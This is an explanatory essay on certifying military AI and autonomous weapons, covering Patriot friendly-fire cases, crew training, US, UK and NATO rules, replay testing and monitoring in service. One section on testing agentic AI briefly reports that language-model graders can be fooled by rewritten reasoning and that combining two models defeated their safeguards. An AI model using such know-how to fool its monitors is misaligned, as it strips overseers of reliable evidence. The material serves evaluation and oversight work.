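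Suppose a controller sees every new route that the hypothetical aircraft proposes, and can accept it or draw her own. The enemy jams satellite navigation during 100 of 1,000 route changes. Without jamming, 2 per cent of the aircraft's routes and 10 per cent of the controller's are bad. With jamming, the figures rise to 60 per cent for the aircraft and 20 per cent for the controller.

| What the controller does | Bad routes in 900 changes without jamming | Bad routes in 100 changes with jamming | Total |
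|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts (over-reliance when there is jamming) | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Always draws her own (under-reliance when there is none) | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Accepts without jamming, draws her own with it | 18 | 20 | 38 |

Calibrated trust halves the number of bad routes without any change to the aircraft or the controller's planning skill. To calibrate her trust, the controller needs to know which conditions the aircraft handles badly and recognise them when they occur. Knowing its overall record is not enough. If she knew only that its routes were good 92 per cent of the time and her own 89 per cent, she would always accept the aircraft's routes, including 60 bad ones under jamming.

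### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army learned the dangers of over-reliance from the Patriot, a missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar detects objects and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the crew authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the main account of how the Army came to use Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed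 that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which left too little time for people to control each engagement. After the war, the Army was very pleased with it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley recalled that he "got nowhere" with a 1992 paper warning of trouble.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defense battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot the Tornado down, killing both men on board. Two days later, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt.

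After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units kept their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them. He either didn't know or didn't remember that in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was searching for a ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

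The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, almost certainly successfully each time. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so it shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000, though not every flight came near a battery. But the two aircraft accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds the F-16 and counts three friendly aircraft in 12 engagements.

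When the screen shows a missile, the crew needs to know how often such a warning turns out to be a friendly aircraft. In that war, it was nearly one time in five. The system mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A crew that considers only the one-in-20,000 rate will trust the system almost completely. The same software's warnings would have deserved far more trust during a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the sky.

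According to the Defense Science Board, the Army trained Patriot operators to trust the software, and Hawley wrote that it expected them to do so without question. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied". *Machine Failing* reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

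After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force overcorrected by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so in Hawley's view this removed Patriot from combat. Fortunately, Iraq launched no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

### What the crews' certification measured

The Patriot crews had passed their certification, but the Army's board of inquiry objected that the Army had given a system this lethal to "crews trained to such a limited standard". The board criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement.

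*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) traces the weakness to how the Army set its standards. The Army listed tasks, each with conditions and a standard to meet. This works for setting up a launcher, where the steps come in a fixed order and an examiner can time them and count errors. But in an air battle, crews choose each action according to what they see, and several sequences can lead to an equally good result. A trainee could therefore meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle.

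Hawley noticed that crews trained by rote become brittle in the same way as the software, because they cope badly with situations nobody anticipated. This undermines the usual reason for keeping a person in charge of a machine, which is that the person adds safety by succeeding where the machine fails. If engineers build the software for expected situations and instructors drill the crew on the same ones, the two are likely to fail together. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

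Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to have expertise, meaning consistently superior performance across the whole job. They cited estimates that a complex skill takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice, depending on how one defines an expert. The lower figure is more than two years of full-time work. The practice has to include hard cases and an instructor who explains why each decision was good or bad. The researchers often saw Patriot units run through scenarios without this feedback, which teaches much less.

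After 2003, the Army changed its training to teach crews to question the system's classifications and to include incidents like those in Iraq. But old habits persisted. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that one unit preparing to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 completed its training events without meeting the objectives for individuals and crews. In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes one later remedy, a desktop course to give less experienced crews practice in difficult decisions about when to fire. In 2017 Hawley wrote that Patriot crews still didn't stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient, and that incidents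 like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Better crews or a better machine?

Investigators can easily blame operators for faults that engineers introduced years earlier. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews probably couldn't have reduced the danger much, because they had too little time and information to overrule the system. The electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft worked very badly, as they had in many exercises, and some batteries had poor communications even with their own battalion headquarters.

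This is persuasive for the Tornado. An expert with one minute and no reliable identification signal might well have fired too. It is less persuasive for the F/A-18, where the director lacked one simple fact about his own equipment. A crew that had practised the new standby procedure with him might have caught the error, but the procedure was only days old, so nobody can have practised it much. Hawley thought the director did not deserve the official reprimand that the board recommended. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* similarly concluded that the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

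Two naval accidents in *Machine Failing* show how design can produce false beliefs that training then has to correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. One engineer had argued loudly for a rate-of-climb indicator, but the display had none, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's commander had not understood some of the automated steering functions during sea trials. Partly for that reason, he under-relied on the automation and habitually used a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards.

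*Machine Failing* recommends that operators help shape the software from the start, because it is usually too late to change the design by the time they train on a finished system. Hawley agreed, and he also considered it unreasonable to expect anyone to watch a complex automated system for hours and then intervene reliably within a minute. Qualifying operators cannot fix a job that people are bad at, so assessors should be able to reject the job itself as well as the candidates for it.

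### What service members say they trust

In a Brookings commentary, Paul Lushenko (2024) reported survey experiments on what makes American service members trust a machine partner. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the US armed forces draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled weapon or sensor in a war against a near-equal enemy and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the machine's purpose, accuracy and who supervised it.

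The officers were often sceptical. They trusted a machine more if it did non-lethal work such as gathering intelligence, had human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. They also cared whether it spared civilians, protected their own troops, helped the mission and complied with international law. They trusted machines that carried out strikes autonomously much less. One officer wanted any strike system with no human to hold accountable to be more than 95 per cent accurate.

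In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the machines more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to accept misidentified targets, particularly if the machine contributed a lot to the mission. If that attitude lasts, an air force can't assume one training course will calibrate everyone's trust, since some students will start out trusting the machines too much and others too little.

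Lushenko used convenience samples, which don't represent the US armed forces. Fewer than 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, which helps in comparing one description with another but doesn't make the officers more representative. More importantly, they rated imaginary machines. Whether a rating of 4 is too high or too low depends on how good the machine is, and there was no real machine to check. What people say may also differ from what they do. Lushenko cited earlier work by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators, among others, disputed their findings.

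Army researchers have since questioned soldiers who used actual robots. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live firing. The machines included armed drones and four-legged robots carrying weapons. Existing questionnaires on trust in automation came mostly from civilians, so the team wrote a new one. It asked, among other things, whether soldiers would prefer the machine or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire.

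The answers did not form a clear measure of trust. A statistical analysis sorted them into four groups: following the mission plan, danger or negligence, comparison with a soldier, and an odd group in which positive questions about trust had a negative score. The team attributed part of this to confusing questions and planned to revise them. In one live-fire trial, three groups of soldiers used drones that performed with different degrees of success. The design was promising because researchers could check whether trust followed performance. The trial ended when all three drones had broken, and the team had not yet published results on how much the soldiers trusted them.

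A questionnaire may be the wrong instrument, because a controller who always accepts the aircraft's routes and one who rejects them only under jamming could both truthfully answer "4 out of 5". To distinguish them, an examiner could show each controller 40 recorded situations, half with good routes and half with bad ones. The examiner would then count the bad routes each controller accepts, to measure over-reliance, and the good routes each rejects, to measure under-reliance.

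### Handlers and whole units

Roff and Danks suggested that each autonomous weapon should have a specialist handler, as a military dog does. The handler would work with the machine for a long time, learn its dispositions and advise everyone else. A platoon doesn't need to understand a dog that searches for explosives if the dog's handler can tell a real find from a distraction.

The case for this remedy rests mostly on the analogy with dog handlers, which holds in some respects. A handler can build up the thousands of hours that a rotating crew never gets. Unlike a dog handler's knowledge of one dog, what a machine's handler learns applies to every aircraft with the same software, though an update can suddenly make that knowledge out of date. People have also had thousands of years to learn how dogs show fear or confusion, whereas a route-planner gives only the signs that its engineers provide.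 The unit also becomes dependent on one person, who may be asleep or dead when needed, or may be too fond of the machine.

Roff and Danks also wanted the machine to train with the whole unit. The Navy's research after the *Vincennes* supports the general idea. Hawley and colleagues report that after more than ten years of work, the Navy concluded that ships had to train teams as well as individuals, and develop their ability to adapt to ambiguous situations. The F/A-18 case shows why individual drills aren't enough. The director's order was sensible for launchers in one mode and fatal for launchers in another, and the error arose between two groups who could each have performed their own drills perfectly.

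Unit training has to include surprises, or crews will learn to expect a machine that never goes wrong. In the Navy's tests of Aegis, crews could often work out where an attack would come from, because the test ranges allowed threats only from a predictable area. They could also tell that an attack was about to start when aircraft left the test area. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on. Hawley and colleagues added that repeating the incidents of 2003 would not be enough, since the next war would bring different ones. Too many staged failures could also leave crews convinced that the machine is usually wrong. Instructors should therefore give crews the real failure rates separately, because crews can't infer them from the number of failures in training.

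### What repetition teaches

Pilots in trials of the US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen reportedly asked for less information about what the jets were doing after flying with them repeatedly. They may have learned which information matters, which would help in a fight, when they have little attention to spare. But they may also have stopped checking because, as Hawley noted, long periods of successful operation make people complacent.

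Repetition mainly teaches what a machine usually does. Suppose the invented aircraft turns away when its radio link weakens, and in 30 exercises the approaching fighters always jam the link. Its controllers see it turn away whenever fighters approach and conclude that it avoids fighters. They have predicted its behaviour correctly 30 times, but they will be wrong the first time an enemy fighter arrives without a jammer. In the terms used earlier, they have mistaken thin trust for thick trust.

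Hawley and colleagues similarly argue that users who lack a sound mental model, an internal picture of how the system works, can manage when things go normally but are often at a loss when something unexpected happens. Trainees who don't receive a model from their instructors will invent one, and it may be wrong. The researchers also distinguish practice, which turns knowledge into skill, from later reflection, in which experts rebuild their understanding of the whole subject. More flights provide practice but don't guarantee that reflection.

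Repetition can teach controllers why the aircraft acts as it does if instructors change one condition at a time. They could send fighters without jammers, then jammers without fighters, and ask the controllers to predict the aircraft's action before it happens. If tests have confirmed the machine's explanations, instructors could then use its debrief to show why each wrong prediction was wrong. They could also use the exercise to find out what the pilots' falling demand for information means, by planting an error in the wingman's plan and seeing whether the pilots who ask for less still notice it.

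### Human readiness as a checkpoint

The Pentagon rates a technology's maturity on a nine-step technology readiness scale, which ends with a system proven in operations. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposed five further checks for military AI, including a human readiness level. This level covers whether users know the system's limits and failure modes, understand its display, and trust it as much as its performance warrants, and whether procedures specify when they should intervene. The other four checks concern the machine's goals, test results, oversight and data.

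A separate checkpoint stops a programme from using excellent trial results to make up for unprepared users. Browne and Bailey would allow an urgent system into service with a known weakness in one area, but it would be recorded and commanders would have to plan for it. They admit that assessors may have to rely on subjective judgements, and that people can't train fully until the system is nearly finished. By then there will be strong pressure to field it.

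As evidence, they suggest training completion rates, performance in exercises, or simulator tests in which operators must respond correctly. Some of these are much better evidence than others. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have passed a check of training completion, and so would the unit that finished its training events in 2006 without meeting their objectives. A simulator test that included unfamiliar failures would have been much more likely to reveal the problem.

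### Grading the team

A machine and its users can qualify separately without showing how well they work together. In the example of the 1,000 route changes, the aircraft's own routes are good 92 per cent of the time and the controller's 89 per cent. Together they reach 96 per cent if she accepts the aircraft's routes in clear conditions and overrules them under jamming. If she does the opposite, they fall to 85 per cent, which is worse than either alone. An examiner who knew only the two separate scores could not predict which result a team would get.

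To qualify the team, the examiner would put the real controller, analysts and headquarters staff into the same exercise as the aircraft, without telling them what will go wrong. Partway through, the enemy starts jamming. The examiner grades whether the controller notices, how long she takes to understand the situation and whether she rejects the bad routes while still accepting the good ones. Later, the examiner runs the test with the bus among the lorries. The staff also change the aircraft's operating mode and pass an order through two headquarters. The team fails if the officer who gives the order and the person who carries it out understand its words differently, as happened with the Patriot's launchers.

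Finally, the examiner stops the exercise and asks each person separately what the aircraft will do next, why, and what its plan requires them to do. Wrong answers matter even if the mission is going well, because they show where the team will fail when conditions change. If the controller and headquarters give different answers, at least one of them misunderstands the aircraft.

Such examinations are expensive. Testing one copy of the software can provide evidence about every other copy, but a good result from one squadron is much weaker evidence about the next, whose controllers may be more trusting or more tired. The US Army accepts this expense with its working dogs, certifying each dog and handler together and requiring a new certification when the handler changes.

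## Granting, renewing and withdrawing the qualification

The officers who sign a pilot's certificate usually work on the same base and can ask one another about the candidate. In the United States, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. They may never see it operate, so they have to rely on what testers, engineers and lawyers tell them.

### Three signatures, twice

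The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (Emmons, 2023) reports that the Pentagon reissued it on 25 January 2023 and set up a working group on autonomous weapons. Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. SOFREP's *DoD on Killer AI Robots* reports that laboratory work and field experiments need no such review, and that the deputy secretary of defense can waive either review for an urgent military need.

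The directive covers both the weapon and its users. The services must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. If engineers change the software after initial operational testing, testers must evaluate any new operating state and run regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. The services must also certify that operators have had training in the weapon's capabilities and procedures. These requirements are meant to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

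The directive sets no failure rate or number of trials. It requires "sufficient confidence" and lets the officials decide how much is sufficient, much as the Air Force lets its examiners decide what counts as "good judgment". But an examiner has watched many pilots, while the officials may have reviewed very few weapons. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell how many have been reviewed.

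The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack from the senior review, and this probably includes a missile battery like the Patriots of 2003. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, so the hypothetical reconnaissance aircraft would need none of these signatures, even when artillery officers were using its reports to decide whether to fire.

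At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Military Times reported, the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited new technology, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is the latest one that outsiders can examine, though the Pentagon may have issued a new one without announcing it.

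### What Britain and NATO require

Britain's rules cover all AI in defence, armed or not. The Ministry of Defence published principles in 2022. In November 2024 it issued a directive on dependable AI, which sets out how its staff should apply those principles. In 2021, NATO's members agreed on their own principles for using AI.

| Rules | Required of the machine | Required of its people |
|---|---|---|
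| US directive (2023), for autonomous weapons | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. Attacks stay within the intended time and area. New tests after changes. | Certified training. Commanders and operators able to exercise appropriate judgement. |
| UK principles (2022) and directive (2024), for all defence AI | Performance within set limits, which testers check again as the system learns or moves to a new setting. A design its users can understand. | Suitably qualified staff. Clear human responsibility throughout the system's life, with a senior officer for responsible AI in each defence organisation. |
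| NATO principles (2021), for allies' use of AI | A well-defined use, with testing for that use throughout the system's life. A way to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves. | Clear human accountability and appropriate interaction between people and the machine. |

NATO's "well-defined use" resembles a licence for named missions, and Britain requires new tests when the setting changes, even if the software has not. Neither sets a pass mark. NATO's principles also leave certification largely to its members, so one ally could accept an aircraft that another rejects.

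No treaty sets a common minimum. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that a November conference in Geneva produced no binding rules and gave countries two more years to propose some.

### How a machine's qualification goes out of date

A pilot's qualification expires after 17 months because people forget. They forget gradually, so an examiner who passes a pilot in March can be fairly sure that the pilot will fly in much the same way in June.

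Software doesn't lose skill through disuse. If the Air Force stored the invented aircraft for two years and then switched it on, the route-planner would make the same decisions from the same data. Requiring the aircraft to have flown recently would tell an assessor something about its engine and batteries, but almost nothing about its planning. However, an engineer can change all of the planner's decisions overnight, and even an unaltered planner can become wrong about which routes are safe if the enemy buys a new radar.

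A machine's currency should therefore depend mainly on what has changed since its trials. The authority could list in advance the events that reopen the approval:

- a software version that behaves differently from the tested one on more than a set share of missions
- a new sensor, radio or weapon, even if the software stays the same
- a move to a climate or type of mission that the trials barely covered
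- an enemy tactic that nobody used in the trials
- a change in who supervises the aircraft, or how
- an accident, or more failures in service than the trials led testers to expect.

An expiry date is still useful as a backstop, because it makes someone look for changes that nobody reported.

### Corrected software by the next morning

The developers of the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen want to be able to correct a fault overnight. If a squadron flies the invented aircraft 20 times a day, it needs 15 days to complete the 299 clean flights that demonstrate a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. But if new software arrives every morning, those 15 days yield only 20 flights for each of 15 versions, and 20 clean flights leave open a failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

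The authority needs a way to reuse old evidence when a system is corrected. If the Air Force held back each correction until it had completed a full trial, the squadron would fly for two weeks with a fault that the engineers already knew how to fix, which could be worse than risking a hasty update.

Sometimes a change affects only one part of the system. If engineers adjust a camera's exposure and can show that the route planner never uses its images, the earlier evidence about route planning still applies. It is much harder to show that earlier evidence still applies to a retrained neural network, because the training may have altered its response to any input.

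Testers can also replay recorded missions. After 100 days the squadron has 2,000 of them. Suppose the new version makes exactly the same decisions as the fully tested version on 1,992 missions and different ones on the other eight. It can only do worse on missions where the two differ, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of missions on which they differ.

The share is 0.4 per cent, or at most about 0.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the old version's trials could not rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, the new version's rate could be as high as about 1.7 per cent. Testers can spend the morning on the eight missions, which is far more practical than flying another 299.

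They have to compare each new version with the last fully tested one. If they compared it only with the previous day's, ten changes of 0.4 per cent could add up to 4 per cent without any one of them looking alarming. The method also works only if future missions resemble the recorded ones, so it can't qualify the aircraft for the Arctic. A correction that changed the aircraft's decisions on 300 of the 2,000 missions would need a new trial.

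To grant, renew or withdraw the qualification, testers need to know exactly which software flew on which day. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules, in force since 8 September 2026, that help with this. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and main datasets. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. This review is useful, but a reviewer reading a planner's code can easily miss a change in behaviour that would show up in a replay.

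### Monitoring in service

An approval that lapses when failures become too common works only if someone counts the failures. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials who each worked on a Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. Still, monitoring is best planned before an aircraft enters service, because engineers have to build the recording into it.

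Onboard software can check whether the aircraft is still within the limits of its licence, for example whether the wind is too strong or someone is jamming its navigation. The software can also block a forbidden action before the aircraft takes it, as the X-62A's supervisor did. The squadron on the ground can count results over weeks.

Suppose the aircraft flies 100 missions a week, and the authority suspends the approval after any week with four or more failures. An aircraft that fails on 1 per cent of missions would reach that limit by chance about one week in 54. If an update raised its failure rate to 5 per cent, it would reach the limit in about three weeks out of four. A limit of two failures would catch a bad update sooner, but it would also ground an aircraft with the original 1 per cent failure rate about one week in four. The authority has to weigh missing a bad update against grounding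 a good aircraft, and the right limit depends on how much harm a failure does.

Some monitors update their baseline for normal behaviour during operation, which reduces false alarms. But if the aircraft turned for home slightly more often each month, such a monitor could add the change to its baseline and never raise the alarm. The squadron needs a fixed record of how the aircraft behaved when it qualified, and people who look for failures that monitors don't detect. In the supply column case, every report was accurate and on time, so a monitor that checked the reports would have found nothing wrong.

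### The August 2026 review of testing for AI agents

The invented aircraft's planner can stay the same between updates, but some of the systems that armed forces are now buying can't. An AI agent is a language model, or a similar model, connected to a memory and a set of tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which such agents will search intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing.

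In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing methods can support such a promise. Command and control is the work of directing forces, from maintaining a picture of the battlefield to assigning units. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document stated what to examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then worked out what each method assumes about what it tests, and compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate. They also held about a dozen interviews with testers, buyers and policy specialists.

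They found eight assumptions, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can represent many | Two reassignments of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The system's connections are fixed | An ally's system, or a new tool, joins after certification |
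| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step affects the next, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, perhaps because of new intelligence or perhaps because it misread the commander |
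| Tested parts predict the whole | Separate agents produce sound plans for supplies and for strikes that assume different timetables |
| An operator can understand the system and step in | Recommendations arrive so fast that approval becomes routine |

An armed force could carry out all the usual tests correctly and still have this problem. The results would be true of the system it tested, but the force would not have fully shown that they apply to the one in service.

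The researchers then proposed ten claims that testers might still be able to support, and looked for methods of supporting them. Three are about specifying the system: it works within a stated role and context, assessors can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine, and software checks the most serious actions against rules before the agent takes them. Three are about stability: testers can distinguish a real change from the normal variation between runs, trace it to its cause, and correct the error everywhere the agent has stored it, soon enough to matter. Four are about groups of agents: testers can measure how a group differs from its members, observe the messages between them, trace a failure to its origin, and detect behaviour that only the group shows.

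The evidence for these claims is uneven. Richard and colleagues thought the most recoverable ones were a limited mission, checks on each step of the agent's work, enforceable rules and a measured spread between runs, but even these depend on methods that are still immature. For example, testers can use another language model to grade an agent's steps, but such graders can be fooled. In one experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Groups of models are even harder to assess. An attacker who combined two models got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time, which separate tests would not have predicted because each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time.

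The review locates the gaps better than it measures them. The researchers tested no agents, and inferred most of the difficulties by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of methods. They found interviewees through personal contacts and couldn't see classified work. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in a headquarters. The researchers also left the operator's ability to supervise for later research, though it is the safeguard that officials mention most often.

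Their most useful conclusion for an approving authority is that some evidence can only come from service, so the decision to field an agent has to be "a continuing act". One method they describe is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the system exactly as it was when it qualified. Testers regularly give the twin a sample of real inputs and compare its decisions with those of the system in service.

Suppose the invented aircraft has a memory and learns from each flight where it tends to meet radars. Every week its testers replay 200 decisions through the twin. If two runs of the same version normally disagree on 2 per cent of decisions, chance alone should produce about four disagreements a week, and ten or more in less than 1 per cent of weeks. Ten disagreements are therefore a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The aircraft may have learned something useful, so a person has to judge which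 version was right in each case.

Where testers can't get the evidence, Richard and colleagues would have the authority record the remaining uncertainty, name who is responsible for it and state when the approval expires. They borrow from other fields that license things that change. American medical regulators, for instance, let a manufacturer agree with them in advance on a limited range of future modifications, which then don't each need new approval. An air force could approve small updates to a planner in advance in the same way, with the replay comparison as the limit.

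### The 2026 push for faster approval

American policy is moving towards quicker decisions. The administration asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's working group on autonomous systems, up from $225 million. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered a directly reporting manager for unmanned systems. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt set deadlines for that work two months later.

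The clearest change to approvals concerns systems that detect or stop drones. Not all of these are autonomous, and some are only passive sensors. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* described a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals while others finish the paperwork. They must use approvals and test results from other services. No service may repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days.

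There is a good case for much of this. Unidentified drones have been flying over American bases, and a commander waiting for permission to use a jammer remains exposed to them, so refusing a request is not always the safe choice. If the Army has tested a system properly, a second identical test by the Navy adds little. An interim approval can also work like a learner's licence. At 20 flights a day, the invented aircraft would give testers 600 results in thirty days, if someone scored them. Under the memorandum, delivering a system does not count as a success until people can use it lawfully and safely, which requires training. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, added that it does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety.

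The danger is that officials with many requests to decide may approve them because refusing takes more work. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November version tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The reported provisions include no matching record of the risk of acting. The Air Force's procedure for pilots is more even-handed, since a reviewing officer can record disagreement with an examiner without anyone treating it as a delay.

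Shared approvals are also riskier for software than for hardware. A jammer that passed its tests in the desert is the same device in Virginia, though it may interfere with an airport there. But an autonomous system may have had three updates since the other service tested it, and someone has to decide whether those are a "material change". Interim approvals carry a further risk because people come to depend on the system and extend the approval whether or not the evidence has arrived. An interim approval should therefore end automatically unless someone signs a new one.

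Supporters and critics of the push disagree partly about what causes the delays. The memorandum fixes a real problem if the evidence exists and only the signature is outstanding, but a faster signature won't produce missing evidence. The auditors' report suggests that missing evidence is common enough to worry about. The office that helps Pentagon teams follow the guidelines on responsible AI was authorized to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Filling the other seven would probably speed up some approvals without lowering any standard.

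So far the memorandum applies only to counter-drone systems, but ambitions for other weapons are growing. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Senator Ruben Gallego argued for deliberating first, "because bad things could happen", in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

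Developers may also lose some of their power to object. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy that requires vendors to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". The Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the May hearing that a private company should not decide the rules. Her point about democracy is fair, but the developer may be the only party that knows where its model fails, so the authority should at least have to read the developer's objections before signing.

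### Grounding every copy

A pilot who loses a qualification has to fly under supervision and is embarrassed, and the loss can end a career. After two F-15s shot down two helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the Air Force barred both pilots and several of the radar aircraft's crew from flying duties for three years. Other pilots hear about such cases and take more care.

The main purpose of withdrawing a machine's approval is to stop the fault from recurring. The machine learns nothing from the withdrawal, though its manufacturer may well learn from losing a contract. Since every copy has the same software, a serious error by one aircraft counts against all 150 in the fleet. The authority can ground them all within minutes, which it could not do with pilots and would not want to.

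It can also take milder steps, such as narrowing the licence (for example, by forbidding flight in icing conditions), putting a controller back in charge of every new route, or returning the fleet to the previous software version, whose faults are known. Engineers also have to correct the aircraft's memory, if it has one, or the old software will go on using the false radar positions that caused the accident.

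A commander whose whole fleet would be grounded after an accident has a strong reason to explain the accident away. The authority to ground the fleet should therefore be outside the squadron, and the Air Force should keep enough crewed aircraft, or aircraft with another developer's software, to manage without the grounded ones. After a failed check ride, a different examiner normally gives the re-examination. Similarly, someone other than the engineers who corrected a fault should decide whether the correction worked.

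### Who answers for a bad approval

A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests "with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. Software can't be held responsible, but the operator of an aircraft that plans its own route may have done nothing except start it, relying on an approval that other people gave.

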